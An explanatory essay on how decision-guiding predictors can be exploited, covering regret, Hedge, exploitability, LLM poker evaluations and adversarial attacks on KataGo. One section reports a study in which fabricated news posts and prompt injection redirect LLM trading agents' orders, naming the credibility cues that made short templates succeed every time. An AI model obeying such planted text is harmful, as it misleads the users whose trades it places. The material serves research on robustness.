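# Exploiting learned predictors, and low regret as a standard for models that guide decisions

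## What is a decision-guiding predictor, and who might exploit it?

A predictor is a model that takes the sequence of past events and returns a probability for each possible next event. Language models, the best-known kind, predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), but the same approach works on events that are not words. In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) cite its use in algorithmic trading and inventory planning. In algorithmic trading, the event is the next price move or the next entry in an exchange's order book, and a trader uses the forecast to decide what to buy or sell. In inventory planning, the event is the next period's demand for a product, and a planner uses the forecast to decide how much to order.

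A decision maker is the person or program that turns a model's probabilities into an action, and what the action earns depends on what happens next. This works well as long as events keep following the patterns in the training data. Rain falls regardless of the forecast, but a rival trader may gain from the decision maker's mistakes. A rival who can influence the events, the model's inputs or the bets based on its forecasts has a reason to look for those mistakes.

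### A game of guessing bits

A small game illustrates most of the problem. In each round, the decision maker guesses a bit, 0 or 1, then sees the true bit and scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one.

The *state* $\theta_t$ is the event to predict in round $t$, here the bit, and the *action* is the guess. A *payoff function* $U(a,\theta)$, which everyone knows in advance, gives what action $a$ earns when the state is $\theta$. Here it equals 1 if $a=\theta$ and 0 otherwise. States and actions are both bits in this game, but for the inventory planner the states are levels of demand and the actions are order quantities.

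The predictor takes the bits so far and returns probabilities for the next one, say 60% for a 1 and 40% for a 0. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive bit in a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence, so a predictor also defines a distribution over sequences.

The obvious way to use the forecast is to choose the *best response*, the action with the highest expected payoff if the prediction is right. At 60/40 in favor of 1, that means guessing 1, for an expected payoff of 0.6. If the bits come from the distribution that the predictor learned, no other rule earns more on average. But the best response is deterministic, and it guesses 1 whether the forecast is 51/49 or 99/1. Anyone who knows the predictor and the past bits can therefore work out the next guess and supply the opposite bit.

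Randomising blunts this. The *quantal best response* plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its expected payoff:

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\text{expected payoff of } a}{\eta}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the temperature. With a 60/40 forecast and a temperature of 0.1, the two weights are $e^{6}$ and $e^{4}$, so the likelier guess gets a probability of $e^{6}/(e^{6}+e^{4}) \approx 0.88$. At a temperature of 1, that probability drops to 0.55, close to a coin flip. As the temperature approaches zero, the rule approaches the best response. When the forecast is right, hedging lowers the expected payoff, which at a temperature of 0.1 is about 0.576 instead of 0.6. Mohri and colleagues prove that this loss never exceeds the temperature times the natural logarithm of the number of actions, which here is 0.069. They set the temperature to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a game of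 $T$ rounds, which gives 0.1 for a hundred rounds.

(They also describe this response, in the guessing game, as sampling from the predictor at temperature $\eta$. That is a loose match to the temperature setting of a language model, which normally acts on the logarithms of the probabilities and would turn 60/40 at 0.1 into roughly 98/2.)

The opponent is whoever chooses the bits. The opponent may know the predictor and the decision maker's rule, but picks each bit at the same moment as the guess, and so cannot see the current coin flip in a randomised rule. An *oblivious* opponent writes down the whole sequence of bits before the game starts, while an *adaptive* opponent may choose each bit based on the guesses so far. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines the distinction by losses: with an oblivious adversary the loss in a round depends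 only on the current action, and with an adaptive one it may also depend on earlier actions. An oblivious opponent who knows a deterministic rule can still make every guess wrong, by simulating the entire game beforehand and writing down the opposite of each guess.

### Measuring the damage: external and swap regret

Total payoff is a poor measure of how well a decision maker played. Earning 0.5 a round is the most anyone can expect if the bits are fair coin flips, but it is a bad result if the opponent sent a 1 every time. Regret accounts for this by comparing the payoff with what some simple alternative would have earned on the same bits.

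The alternative used to measure regret has to be simple, because no rule can guarantee coming close to the best possible sequence of guesses. Blum and Mansour show this in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* with an opponent who, in every round, picks the bit to which the decision maker's rule gives the lower probability. The rule is then right at most half the time, while the best sequence is always right, so no rule can guarantee a gap below one half per round.

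*External regret* compares with the best single action instead. Write $\pi_t(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ in round $t$. Let $G_a=\sum_t U(a,\theta_t)$ be the total that action $a$ would have earned if played in every round, and let $G=\sum_t\sum_a \pi_t(a)\,U(a,\theta_t)$ be the decision maker's own expected total. Then

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \frac{\max_a G_a - G}{T}$$

*Swap regret* asks for more. It takes each action separately, looks at the rounds in which the decision maker played it, and finds the best substitute for those rounds:

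$$R_{\text{swap}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{a}\ \max_{a'}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(a)\left[U(a',\theta_t)-U(a,\theta_t)\right]$$

Blum and Mansour give the example of an investor who learns that they should have bought Microsoft shares every time they bought IBM. If only one such replacement is allowed, the measure is called internal regret. Always playing one fixed action is also a swap, since it replaces every action with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

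Eight rounds are enough to see the two come apart.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The decision maker earned 2. Five of the bits are 0, so always guessing 0 would have earned 5, and external regret is $(5-2)/8 = 0.375$. Swap regret considers the rounds with each guess separately. In the five rounds with a guess of 1, the bits were 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, and switching to 0 would have earned 4 instead of 1, a gain of 3. In the three rounds with a guess of 0, the bits were 0, 1 and 1, and switching to 1 would have earned 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. Swap regret is therefore $(3+1)/8 = 0.5$. It is higher than external regret because the decision maker would have done best by reversing every guess, which no fixed guess can match.

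In the table, each bit after the opening 0 is the opposite of the previous guess. If the opponent chose the bits this way on purpose, a decision maker who guessed 0 throughout would have met a 1 in every round after the first, and would have earned 1, not 5. External regret holds the bits fixed while it changes the guesses, so against an adaptive opponent it describes a game nobody could have played. Arora and colleagues object to standard regret for this reason and propose *policy regret*, which compares with what the alternative would have earned once the opponent had reacted to it. In the table, policy regret against the best fixed guess is $(1-2)/8$, slightly below zero, while external regret is 0.375.

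The objection seems right to me as a point about meaning, but no rule can guarantee that policy regret tends to zero against every adaptive opponent, which is a serious drawback.

An opponent can punish the first action for the rest of the game, whatever actions follow. External regret is still the usual standard, largely because it is possible to guarantee low regret.

### Hedge and its guarantee

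The classic rule with such a guarantee is *Hedge*, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997. It gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far:

$$\pi_t(a) \propto \exp\left(\lambda\sum_{s<t}U(a,\theta_s)\right)$$

Hedge has the same form as the quantal best response, but it uses past payoffs instead of predicted ones. The number $\lambda$ sets how fast the rule reacts. Hedge requires the payoff that every action would have earned, and in the guessing game the true bit gives this after each round.

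For payoffs between 0 and 1, $K$ actions and $\lambda=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, the guarantee is

$$R_{\text{ext}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}$$

for every sequence of states. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets the proof as an exercise, with regret totalled over the game instead of averaged, and notes that no rule can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor. With payoffs that span a wider range the bound grows in proportion, as follows from the version in *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025).

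In the guessing game, the bound is about 0.059 per round after 100 rounds and 0.0059 after 10,000. On the eight bits in the table, Hedge would have earned about 3.93 in expectation. Its regret would have been 0.13 per round, below the eight-round bound of 0.21. Coin flipping would have earned slightly more than Hedge, 4 in expectation. Low regret limits how far Hedge can fall behind the best fixed action, but it doesn't guarantee that Hedge will beat chance on a particular sequence.

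Hedge controls only external regret. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, showed how to convert any rule with low external regret into one with low internal regret. Their chapter extends the conversion to swap regret, but the resulting bound grows faster with the number of actions.

Predictors can also be compared by total variation (TV) distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A 60/40 and a 50/50 forecast of a single bit are 0.1 apart, but Mohri and colleagues compare predictors over whole sequences, where small differences per bit can add up to a distance near 1.

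### Three ways to exploit a predictor

In the guessing game, the opponent's only power is to choose the outcome. A large customer could have similar power in inventory planning. Suppose a fish wholesaler orders stock according to a demand forecast, and one restaurant chain accounts for most of the demand. The chain orders heavily for a month, so the forecast rises and the wholesaler stocks up. In the fifth week the chain orders nothing, waits a day or two, and buys the unsold fish at a clearance price. Even if the predictor was very accurate on years of past orders, that doesn't help here, because the chain chose its orders with the forecast in mind.

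A trader can bet at a predictor's odds without having any power over the outcome. For example, a market maker, a firm that quotes prices at which it will trade with anyone, might offer a contract that pays one dollar if a share rises the next day. The predictor gives a 60% chance of a rise, so the firm sets the price at 60 cents. A trader with better information puts the chance at 75% and buys. If the trader is right, each contract earns 15 cents on average, at the market maker's expense. On another day, when the predictor again gives 60% but the true chance is 40%, the trader sells and makes an average of 20 cents per contract. The market maker could still lose even if the share rose on 60% of the days when the predictor gave 60%, because the trader chooses which days to trade and whether to buy or sell.

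An opponent can also change a predictor's inputs without changing the facts they are supposed to reflect. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*).

Wang and Saxena then tested trading agents built on large language models, which take in market data and news and return an order to buy, sell or hold. Their attacker can only post text in public channels that feed the agent's news. Over roughly 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, fabricated news changed the agent's order in 62% of attempts on average. Prompt injection, meaning text that tells a model to ignore its instructions, changed it in 14%. Two templates of about 30 words each worked every time on all 15 stocks. The wording mattered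 more than the claim. When Wang and Saxena kept the false claim but removed a credibility cue, such as a named source or a "BREAKING" tag, success fell from 100% to zero.

The experiment counts an attack as a success if the post changes the action or quantity in the agent's order, even if the change causes no loss. The main target was a small agent that Wang and Saxena wrote themselves around GPT-4o-mini. The larger GPT-4o resisted some kinds of attack completely, but invented facts still changed its orders 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. Because a single model both interprets the news and chooses the order, we can't tell from the results whether the post corrupted the agent's forecast or the agent responded badly to a sound one.

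In the guessing game, the predictor's only inputs are the past bits, so an opponent who chooses the bits also controls the inputs. In a market, someone can control an agent's inputs without controlling the outcomes. For example, a false post about a chief executive's arrest can change an agent's order even though nobody has been arrested. Hedge uses only past payoffs, so it would ignore both the false post and a true report of an arrest.

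## How much can an accurate predictor lose to an opponent who anticipates it?

Regret in the guessing game is at most 1 per round. A decision maker with an accurate predictor has regret near or below zero when the bits come from the source the predictor learned, but its regret can be close to 1 per round when an opponent picks the bits.

### When the forecast is right

Suppose the predictor has learned its source perfectly, so that after any history its forecast matches the true probabilities of the next state. The decision maker plays the best response, $a_t$. Lemma 2.1 of Mohri and colleagues covers this case, and the proof is short. Let $h$ be the history before round $t$, and let $a$ be any fixed action. The best response maximises the expected payoff under the forecast, and the forecast is true, so

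$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a_t,\theta_t)\mid h\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[U(a,\theta_t)\mid h\right]$$

Averaging over histories and adding up the rounds gives

$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U(a,\theta_t)-U(a_t,\theta_t)\big)\right]\ \le\ 0$$

No action chosen in advance does better in expectation than best responding to accurate predictions, and fixed actions often do much worse. If each bit differs from the previous one 90% of the time, the best responder guesses correctly in 90% of rounds. Always guessing the same bit is correct in about half of them, so the best responder's regret is about −0.4 per round.

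The lemma as printed is stronger than this, and it is false. It puts the maximum inside the expectation, so it compares the decision maker with whichever action turned out best on the bits that came up. A single toss of a fair coin is a counterexample. Any guess earns 0.5 in expectation, but whichever of the two fixed guesses matches the toss earns 1, so expected regret is 0.5.

The gap per round shrinks as the game gets longer. Over 1,024 tosses of a fair coin, every rule scores 512 on average. The more frequent bit comes up about 524.8 times on average, because the count of 1s usually differs a little from half. Expected regret is therefore about 12.8 points in total, or 0.0125 per round. Expected regret per round is close to $1/\sqrt{2\pi T}$ for a fair coin. For $K$ actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, it is never more than $\sqrt{2\ln K/T}$ when the forecast is right.

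Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, distinguish pseudo-regret, which takes the maximum outside the expectation, from expected regret, which takes it inside. Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret. They also explain that random fluctuations generally rule out any bound on total expected regret better than order $\sqrt{T}$, or $1/\sqrt{T}$ per round.

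The correction is small, and Mohri and colleagues don't rely on the false version when they later prove that a predictor can be modified safely. But it does affect how to interpret a measured regret, since a regret of 0.01 after a thousand rounds doesn't indicate a bad forecast or a hostile opponent. The fair coin also shows that no rule could guarantee regret below 0.0125 over 1,024 rounds. Hedge guarantees at most 0.018.

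Real predictors are never perfect, but small errors reduce the payoff only slightly as long as the source stays the same. If the forecast in some round is within a TV distance of $\varepsilon$ of the truth, each action's expected payoff under the forecast is off by at most $\varepsilon$, so the best response to the forecast loses at most $2\varepsilon$. Often the loss is zero, as when a forecast of 55/45 leads to the same guess as the true 60/40.

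### When the opponent can work out the next guess

Mohri and colleagues prove in Lemma 2.2 that for any predictor, there is a payoff function and a sequence of states on which a decision maker who plays the best response to its predictions has regret of at least one half.

The guessing game supplies the payoff function. An opponent who knows the predictor can compute each guess $a_t$ and send $1-a_t$, so the decision maker scores 0 in every round. One of the two bits must make up at least half of the sequence, so always guessing that bit would have scored at least $T/2$, and

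$$R_{\text{ext}}\ \ge\ \frac{T/2-0}{T}=\frac12$$

Suppose a predictor forecasts from the counts so far, so the decision maker guesses whichever bit has been more common, and 0 in a tie. The first guess is 0, so the opponent sends a 1. Now 1 is ahead, so the decision maker guesses 1 and the opponent sends a 0. That restores the tie, and the cycle repeats. The decision maker gets every bit wrong, even though the sequence just alternates between 1 and 0 and is easy to predict.

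A cleverer predictor would notice the alternation, but the opponent would then send a different sequence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. The shortest program for that sequence is longer than the predictor's by at most a fixed amount, because a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and flipping each answer. A more complex predictor may force the opponent to send a more complex sequence, but the predictor still scores 0.

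The lemma requires a payoff function for which the best action depends on the outcome. If one order size were best for an inventory planner at every level of demand, a best responder would always choose it and have no regret, whatever the opponent did.

### Why randomising is not enough

Quantal best responses are randomised, so the opponent can't know the next guess for certain. They bring regret down towards zero as the game gets longer when the predictor counts past bits, but they barely help other predictors.

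Take a model that gives 1 a probability of 1/3 in every round, whatever has happened before. At a temperature of 0.1, the quantal best response guesses 1 with probability

$$\frac{e^{3.33}}{e^{3.33}+e^{6.67}}\approx 0.034$$

If the opponent sends nothing but 1s, the decision maker earns 0.034 per round. Always guessing 1 would have earned 1, so regret is about 0.97. (The example comes from Mohri and colleagues, but their text has the opponent send all 0s. That must be a slip, because the decision maker would then be right about 97% of the time.)

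Raising the temperature makes the guesses more even, but it also throws away the value of a good forecast:

| Response | Chance of guessing 1 | Expected payoff if 1s really come up a third of the time | Regret against all 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.655 | 0.97 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.554 | 0.66 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.42 | 0.528 | 0.58 |
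| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No temperature gets regret below one half for this model, because its forecast never changes. Even a hundred 1s in a row have no effect on the next guess. With the temperature that Mohri and colleagues use, $1/\sqrt{T}$, regret is worse in a longer game, because the temperature is lower and the decision maker guesses 0 more often.

### Why training accuracy puts no limit on the loss

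The constant forecast can be perfectly accurate, though it may look like the work of a badly trained model. If every training sequence came from a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time, then 1/3 is the right forecast after any history, even fifty 1s in a row. A person would suspect a different coin long before that, but in the training data such a run is only a very rare accident with the same coin.

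Training also barely constrains a predictor's behavior on rare histories. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each bit that occurred, averaged over the training data, so a history affects the loss in proportion to how often it appears in that data.

A second model makes the same forecasts as the constant model, except that when the first ten bits are all 1s, it gives 1 a probability of 99% for the rest of the sequence. The coin produces that opening once in 59,049 sequences, so a training set of 10,000 sequences would probably not contain it. On sequences of 100 bits, the constant model's expected loss is 0.64 per bit, and the second model's is about 0.00004 higher. But against an opponent who sends 1 for all 100 bits, at a temperature of 0.1, the constant model leads to a regret of 0.97 and the second model to about 0.10.

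An opponent who knows about the switch can exploit the second model too, by sending ten 1s followed by ninety 0s, which makes its regret about 0.90. Either failure adds very little to the training loss, because both sequences are extremely rare in the data. But an opponent can choose sequences regardless of how likely they are in the training distribution, and has every reason to look for the rare ones on which the model does badly.

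Mohri and colleagues run into a related difficulty. When two distributions over sequences are exponentially close, no training procedure can efficiently tell their samples apart, even if only one of the distributions leads to low regret.

More varied training data would help in this example. If one training sequence in a thousand came from a coin that lands on 1 with probability 90%, an accurate predictor would favor 1 after a sequence opened with seven 1s. But more varied data doesn't limit the loss in general, because an opponent can look for whatever the data still lack. It also doesn't help a deterministic best responder, because Lemma 2.2 applies regardless of the training data.

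### Trading at the model's odds

A market maker who uses the predictor's probabilities as prices is in a weaker position than someone who guesses bits, because a trader sees the price before acting, while both players in the guessing game move at the same time.

Suppose a contract pays one dollar if the next bit is 1, and the market maker will buy or sell it at the predictor's probability. Under the constant model, the price is 33 cents. A trader who also controls the bit buys the contract, sends a 1, and gains 67 cents every round. A better forecast can't prevent this kind of loss, because the trader can buy and send a 1 whenever the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise sell and send a 0. This gains at least 50 cents per contract. Randomizing the price wouldn't help, because the trader acts after seeing it.

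Most traders have no such control and need a better estimate of the odds. Let the price of a 1 be $p$ while the trader's own probability is $q$. A trader who reinvests everything can split the money each round, putting a share $q$ into contracts that pay on a 1 and the rest into contracts that pay on a 0, at a price of $1-p$. The trader's wealth is then multiplied by $q/p$ after a 1 and by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ after a 0. Over a whole sequence these factors multiply to

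$$\frac{\text{final wealth}}{\text{starting wealth}}=\frac{Q(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T)}{P(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T)}$$

where $Q$ and $P$ are the probabilities that the trader and the model give to the sequence.

The formula makes the link to training loss exact. If the bits really come from $P$, the trader's expected wealth never changes, and the chance of turning one dollar into a thousand is at most one in a thousand. On a sequence that $P$ makes very unlikely, the trader can win an enormous amount. Someone who bets everything on 1 against the constant model, and sees ten 1s in a row, turns one dollar into 59,049 dollars. The logarithm of the trader's gain is the model's total prediction loss on the sequence minus the trader's. A low average loss on training data therefore limits what traders can win on sequences like the training data, but not on others. (In practice a market maker would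 cap the size of the bets. The losses would then add up from round to round instead of multiplying.)

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses this kind of trade to define exploitability. A reasoner assigns probabilities to logical sentences before finding out whether they are true, and those probabilities serve as share prices. The reasoner is exploitable if some efficiently computable trader can reliably make money at those prices. The trader can respond to each day's prices but cannot affect which sentences are true. The paper proves that a computable reasoner can avoid exploitation under these conditions.

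### What the opponent has to know

To hold a deterministic best responder to a score of zero, the opponent has to know what the predictor would output after each history, what other inputs the predictor receives, and how the decision maker turns a forecast into a guess, including how they break ties. The opponent can learn the predictor's outputs by querying a copy, without seeing its internal workings. Legg points out that flipping a bit takes little computation under any reasonable measure, so finding the bad sequence takes little more work than running the predictor.

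Other exploits require much less knowledge of the model. An opponent of the constant model only needs to know that it favors 0. The restaurant chain that emptied the fish wholesaler's stock at clearance prices only had to know that heavy orders raise the forecast. A trader who deals at posted prices may not need to know anything about the model, as long as the trader's own estimate of the odds is better.

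Often an opponent can only guess at the rule. Say the opponent predicts the decision maker's next guess correctly in a share $r$ of the rounds, and always sends the opposite of the predicted guess. The decision maker then scores $1-r$ per round, while the more common bit would have scored at least one half, so

$$R_{\text{ext}}\ \ge\ r-\frac12$$

An opponent who is right 70% of the time causes a regret of at least 0.2. If the opponent does no better than chance, the decision maker scores one half and the formula's lower bound on regret is zero. If the opponent is systematically wrong about the rule, $r$ falls below one half and the decision maker scores more than one half.

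Keeping the rule secret may not work for long if the opponent can watch the guesses. Suppose the opponent has a list of 1,000 deterministic rules, one of which is the real one. In each round, the opponent predicts the guess that most of the remaining rules would make, then removes every rule that didn't match the actual guess. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, so the opponent makes at most nine mistakes, and the decision maker scores at most 9 points over 1,000 rounds. This bound can fail if the real rule isn't on the list, which is likely when the model is large and its training data are private. Even then, a rough imitation that pushes $r$ above one half still lowers the decision maker's score.

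Fresh randomness is harder to learn than a secret rule, because past coin flips don't help predict the next one. Even an opponent who knows a randomised rule perfectly can only bet on the likelier guess. This gives less protection as the forecast moves away from 50/50. At a temperature of 0.1, the opponent anticipates the guess 55% of the time with a 51/49 forecast, and 88% of the time with a 60/40 forecast.

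## How is exploitability measured, and what have tests found?

Exploitability measures how much less a strategy would earn against the worst possible opponent than the decision maker could have guaranteed. It depends only on the strategy and the rules of the game. Regret also depends on the states that came up, so the same strategy can have low regret in one play of the game and high regret in the next.

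### The value of a game

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss. The guessing game is zero-sum if the opponent pays the decision maker a point for every right guess. Suppose the decision maker guesses 1 with probability $p$ in every round. The expected payoff is $p$ if the opponent sends a 1 and $1-p$ if the opponent sends a 0, so an opponent who knows $p$ can hold the decision maker to the smaller of the two. The decision maker can guarantee at most one half, by setting $p=1/2$. The opponent can also hold any decision maker to one half by sending fair coin flips.

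These two guarantees meet at one half, which is the *value* of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value. Write $v$ for the value and $u(\pi,\sigma)$ for the expected payoff of strategy $\pi$ against an opponent who plays $\sigma$. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

For the biased guesser, this is $\tfrac12-\min(p,1-p)$, or simply the distance between $p$ and one half.

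| Chance of guessing 1 | Worst-case payoff | Exploitability | Regret if the opponent always sends the bit that gives this payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.466 | 0.966 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The coin flipper in the top row shows how the two measures differ. No opponent can push its expected score below one half, so its exploitability is zero. But its regret is 0.5 against an opponent who sends only 1s.

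However, a decision maker's shortfall below $v$ is never larger than its regret, because some fixed action earns at least $v$ per round on average against any sequence the opponent sends.

Most published tests concern agents rather than predictors. An agent responds to a situation with an action, such as "raise" or "fold", without reporting a forecast. When it does badly, the cause could be a poor forecast or a poor response to a good one.

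### Exact best responses

The most direct measurement is to calculate the opponent's best play against a fixed strategy, working backward from the last round.

In one two-round guessing game, the decision maker guesses 1 with probability 0.6 in the first round. In the second round, that probability is 0.9 if the first bit was a 1 and 0.5 if it was a 0. After a 1, the opponent should send a 0, which gives the decision maker an expected score of 0.1 for that round. After a 0, either bit gives 0.5. Opening with a 0 therefore gives the decision maker 0.4 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, for a total of 0.9. Opening with a 1 gives 0.6 and then 0.1, for a total of 0.7, so the opponent should send a 1 and then a 0. The value of the two rounds is 1, so exploitability is $(1-0.7)/2=0.15$ per round. An opponent who looked only one round ahead would open with a 0 and find an exploitability of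 only 0.05 per round.

The calculation is more complicated in card games because the opponent can't see the decision maker's cards. It has to weight each possible hand by how likely the strategy is to have reached this point with that hand, then choose a single action for the opponent against all the hands the opponent can't tell apart.

The result is exact, so no opponent can do better. But the calculation requires the strategy's action probabilities after every possible history. A guessing game of 100 rounds has about $10^{30}$ histories, so the calculation is infeasible for a predictor whose forecast depends on the full history. The result also applies only to the strategy as tested. For a language model, the wording of the prompt is part of the strategy, and different wording may lead to different play.

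Game programs have become much less exploitable. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues published a strategy for two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They calculated that its exploitability was just under a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

### Playing against an equilibrium strategy

An easier test is to play many hands against a program that is already close to unexploitable. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models this way. In Leduc Hold'em, a six-card toy version of poker, the opponent was CFR+, an algorithm that plays against itself and reduces its regret at each decision until its strategy approaches an equilibrium. In limit Texas Hold'em, where CFR+ would have taken too much computing time, the opponent was DeepCFR, which approximates the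 same method with a neural network.

Each pairing played 50 hands, then replayed the same 50 with the seats swapped. Swapping seats makes the value of the game zero, so, apart from luck, a model's average loss per hand is a lower bound on its exploitability. All eight models lost to both programs.

| Model | Chips won from CFR+ in 100 hands of Leduc | Chips won from DeepCFR in 100 hands of limit Hold'em |
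|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −114 | −323.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −68.5 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −25 | −57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −54 | −73.5 |
| Llama3-8B | −71 | −206.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −24 | −205 |
| GPT-4o | −8 | −167 |
| o4-mini | −8 | −117 |

A hundred hands is a small sample. In Leduc, a player wins or loses between 1 and 14 chips per hand, so GPT-4o and o4-mini could have lost 8 chips through bad luck, even though swapping seats cancels some of the luck of the deal. The losses in limit Hold'em are larger, but a player can win or lose up to 99 chips on a single hand. All sixteen results are negative, which is stronger evidence than any single result. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may play better.

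Some of the same models beat weaker programs. GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 and 60.5 chips in Leduc from two programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). These wins are listed under GPT-4.1-mini in the paper's table but attributed to GPT-4o in its discussion. Someone who tested the model only against those two programs would have concluded that it played well.

A more serious problem with testing against an equilibrium strategy is that it can miss exploitable habits. In the guessing game, the equilibrium opponent flips a fair coin, so every decision maker earns exactly one half against it. A decision maker who always guesses 0 loses nothing to this opponent, yet has the highest possible exploitability. An equilibrium strategy in poker does win chips from some mistakes, but it doesn't adjust to exploit a particular player's habits. The losses in the table therefore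 probably understate what an opponent could win by studying these models.

Dai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to call a poker solver and follow its advice. Its loss to CFR+ fell from 68.5 chips to 3, and its loss to DeepCFR fell from 101 to 5. Much of the improvement came from using the solver during play, since a version trained on expert play and solver feedback but without a solver to call still lost 34 chips to CFR+ and 70.2 to DeepCFR.

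### Do models act on their own forecasts?

In the poker games, models sometimes made mistakes by not acting on a correct judgment. In one hand, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that its cards were weak and that folding was best, then raised. In another, GPT-4o misjudged its cards, calling a king and a ten weak although they had about a 60% chance of winning.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, separate these two kinds of error. Of the agent tests described here, theirs comes closest to testing a predictor with a decision rule attached. A model repeatedly plays a small game against an opponent who picks each action with a fixed probability in every round. The prompt gives the payoffs and the history of play. The researchers estimate the model's belief about the opponent both by asking the model and by training a linear classifier to read the opponent's strategy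 from the model's internal activations. They then calculate the best response to that belief and compare its payoff with what the model's own play would earn.

For Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, the best response to the belief in the model's activations would have earned more than the model's own choice in about 95% of 1,000 games. The gap remained when the researchers took each model's single most likely action, so randomised play doesn't fully explain it.

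These figures can be read as regret because the opponent's strategy never changes. The best response to it is therefore also the best fixed action, and the payoff that a model misses is its pseudo-regret. Llama 3.1 70B closed 34.4% of the payoff gap between random play and the best response, so its pseudo-regret was about two thirds of a random player's. Best responding to its own decoded belief would have removed 96% of the model's pseudo-regret, so almost all of the loss came from its choice of action rather than its forecast.

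GPT-5.4 mini did much better in games with two actions. Over 300 games, best responding to its stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of them. With three actions, the share rose to 28.1%. These are shares of games and don't measure how much payoff the model missed in each.

The action labels explain part of the gap. When the best response was A, Llama 3.1 70B often chose it with a probability above 0.9. When the best response was B, the model's probability of choosing it was much lower and varied widely. Reversing the order of the two options didn't help, because the model favored the letter A in either position. GPT-5.4 mini leaned toward B instead. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote out their reasoning before answering, showed little of this bias.

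An opponent could exploit a preference for one letter, but the opponents in these games never tried. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that someone could also exploit how the models remember a game. The activations represent the first and latest rounds most clearly, so an opponent might cooperate early, cheat in the middle, and cooperate again near the end. This attack is plausible, but they didn't test it. They measured the payoff the models missed against an indifferent opponent, and a hostile one could cause a larger loss.

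### Training an opponent

When a game is too large for an exact calculation, a tester can freeze the target and train an attacker against it. The attacker plays many games, and reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to higher payoffs more likely. If the target gets a payoff of $x$ against the trained attacker, its exploitability is at least $v-x$.

A failed attack proves very little, although a successful one proves that the weakness exists. Suppose a decision maker flips fair coins to make its guesses, but always guesses 1 after the first 20 rounds if the opponent's first 20 bits match a particular pattern. An opponent who knows the pattern can send it and then send only 0s, which gives an exploitability of 0.49 over 1,000 rounds. An attacker that starts by trying random bits would hit the pattern about once in a million games, and because near misses score no better than other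 sequences, it couldn't work toward the pattern gradually. The tester would probably record an exploitability of zero.

The best-known success of this method is against programs that play Go. In a 2023 paper, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. The attackers didn't play Go well by ordinary standards, but they won more than 97% of games by steering KataGo into positions where it misjudged the safety of a large ring of its own stones. Human experts learned the trick and beat top programs without a computer's help. If the players alternate colors, the value of the game is half a win, so a program that loses 97% of its games has an exploitability of at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

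A follow-up in 2024, by a team with some of the same members, tested three defenses: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. KataGo combines a neural network with search, so we can't infer from these results how a pure predictor would do. The results show that a program can be stronger than every human in ordinary games and still lose nearly every game to an opponent trained against it.

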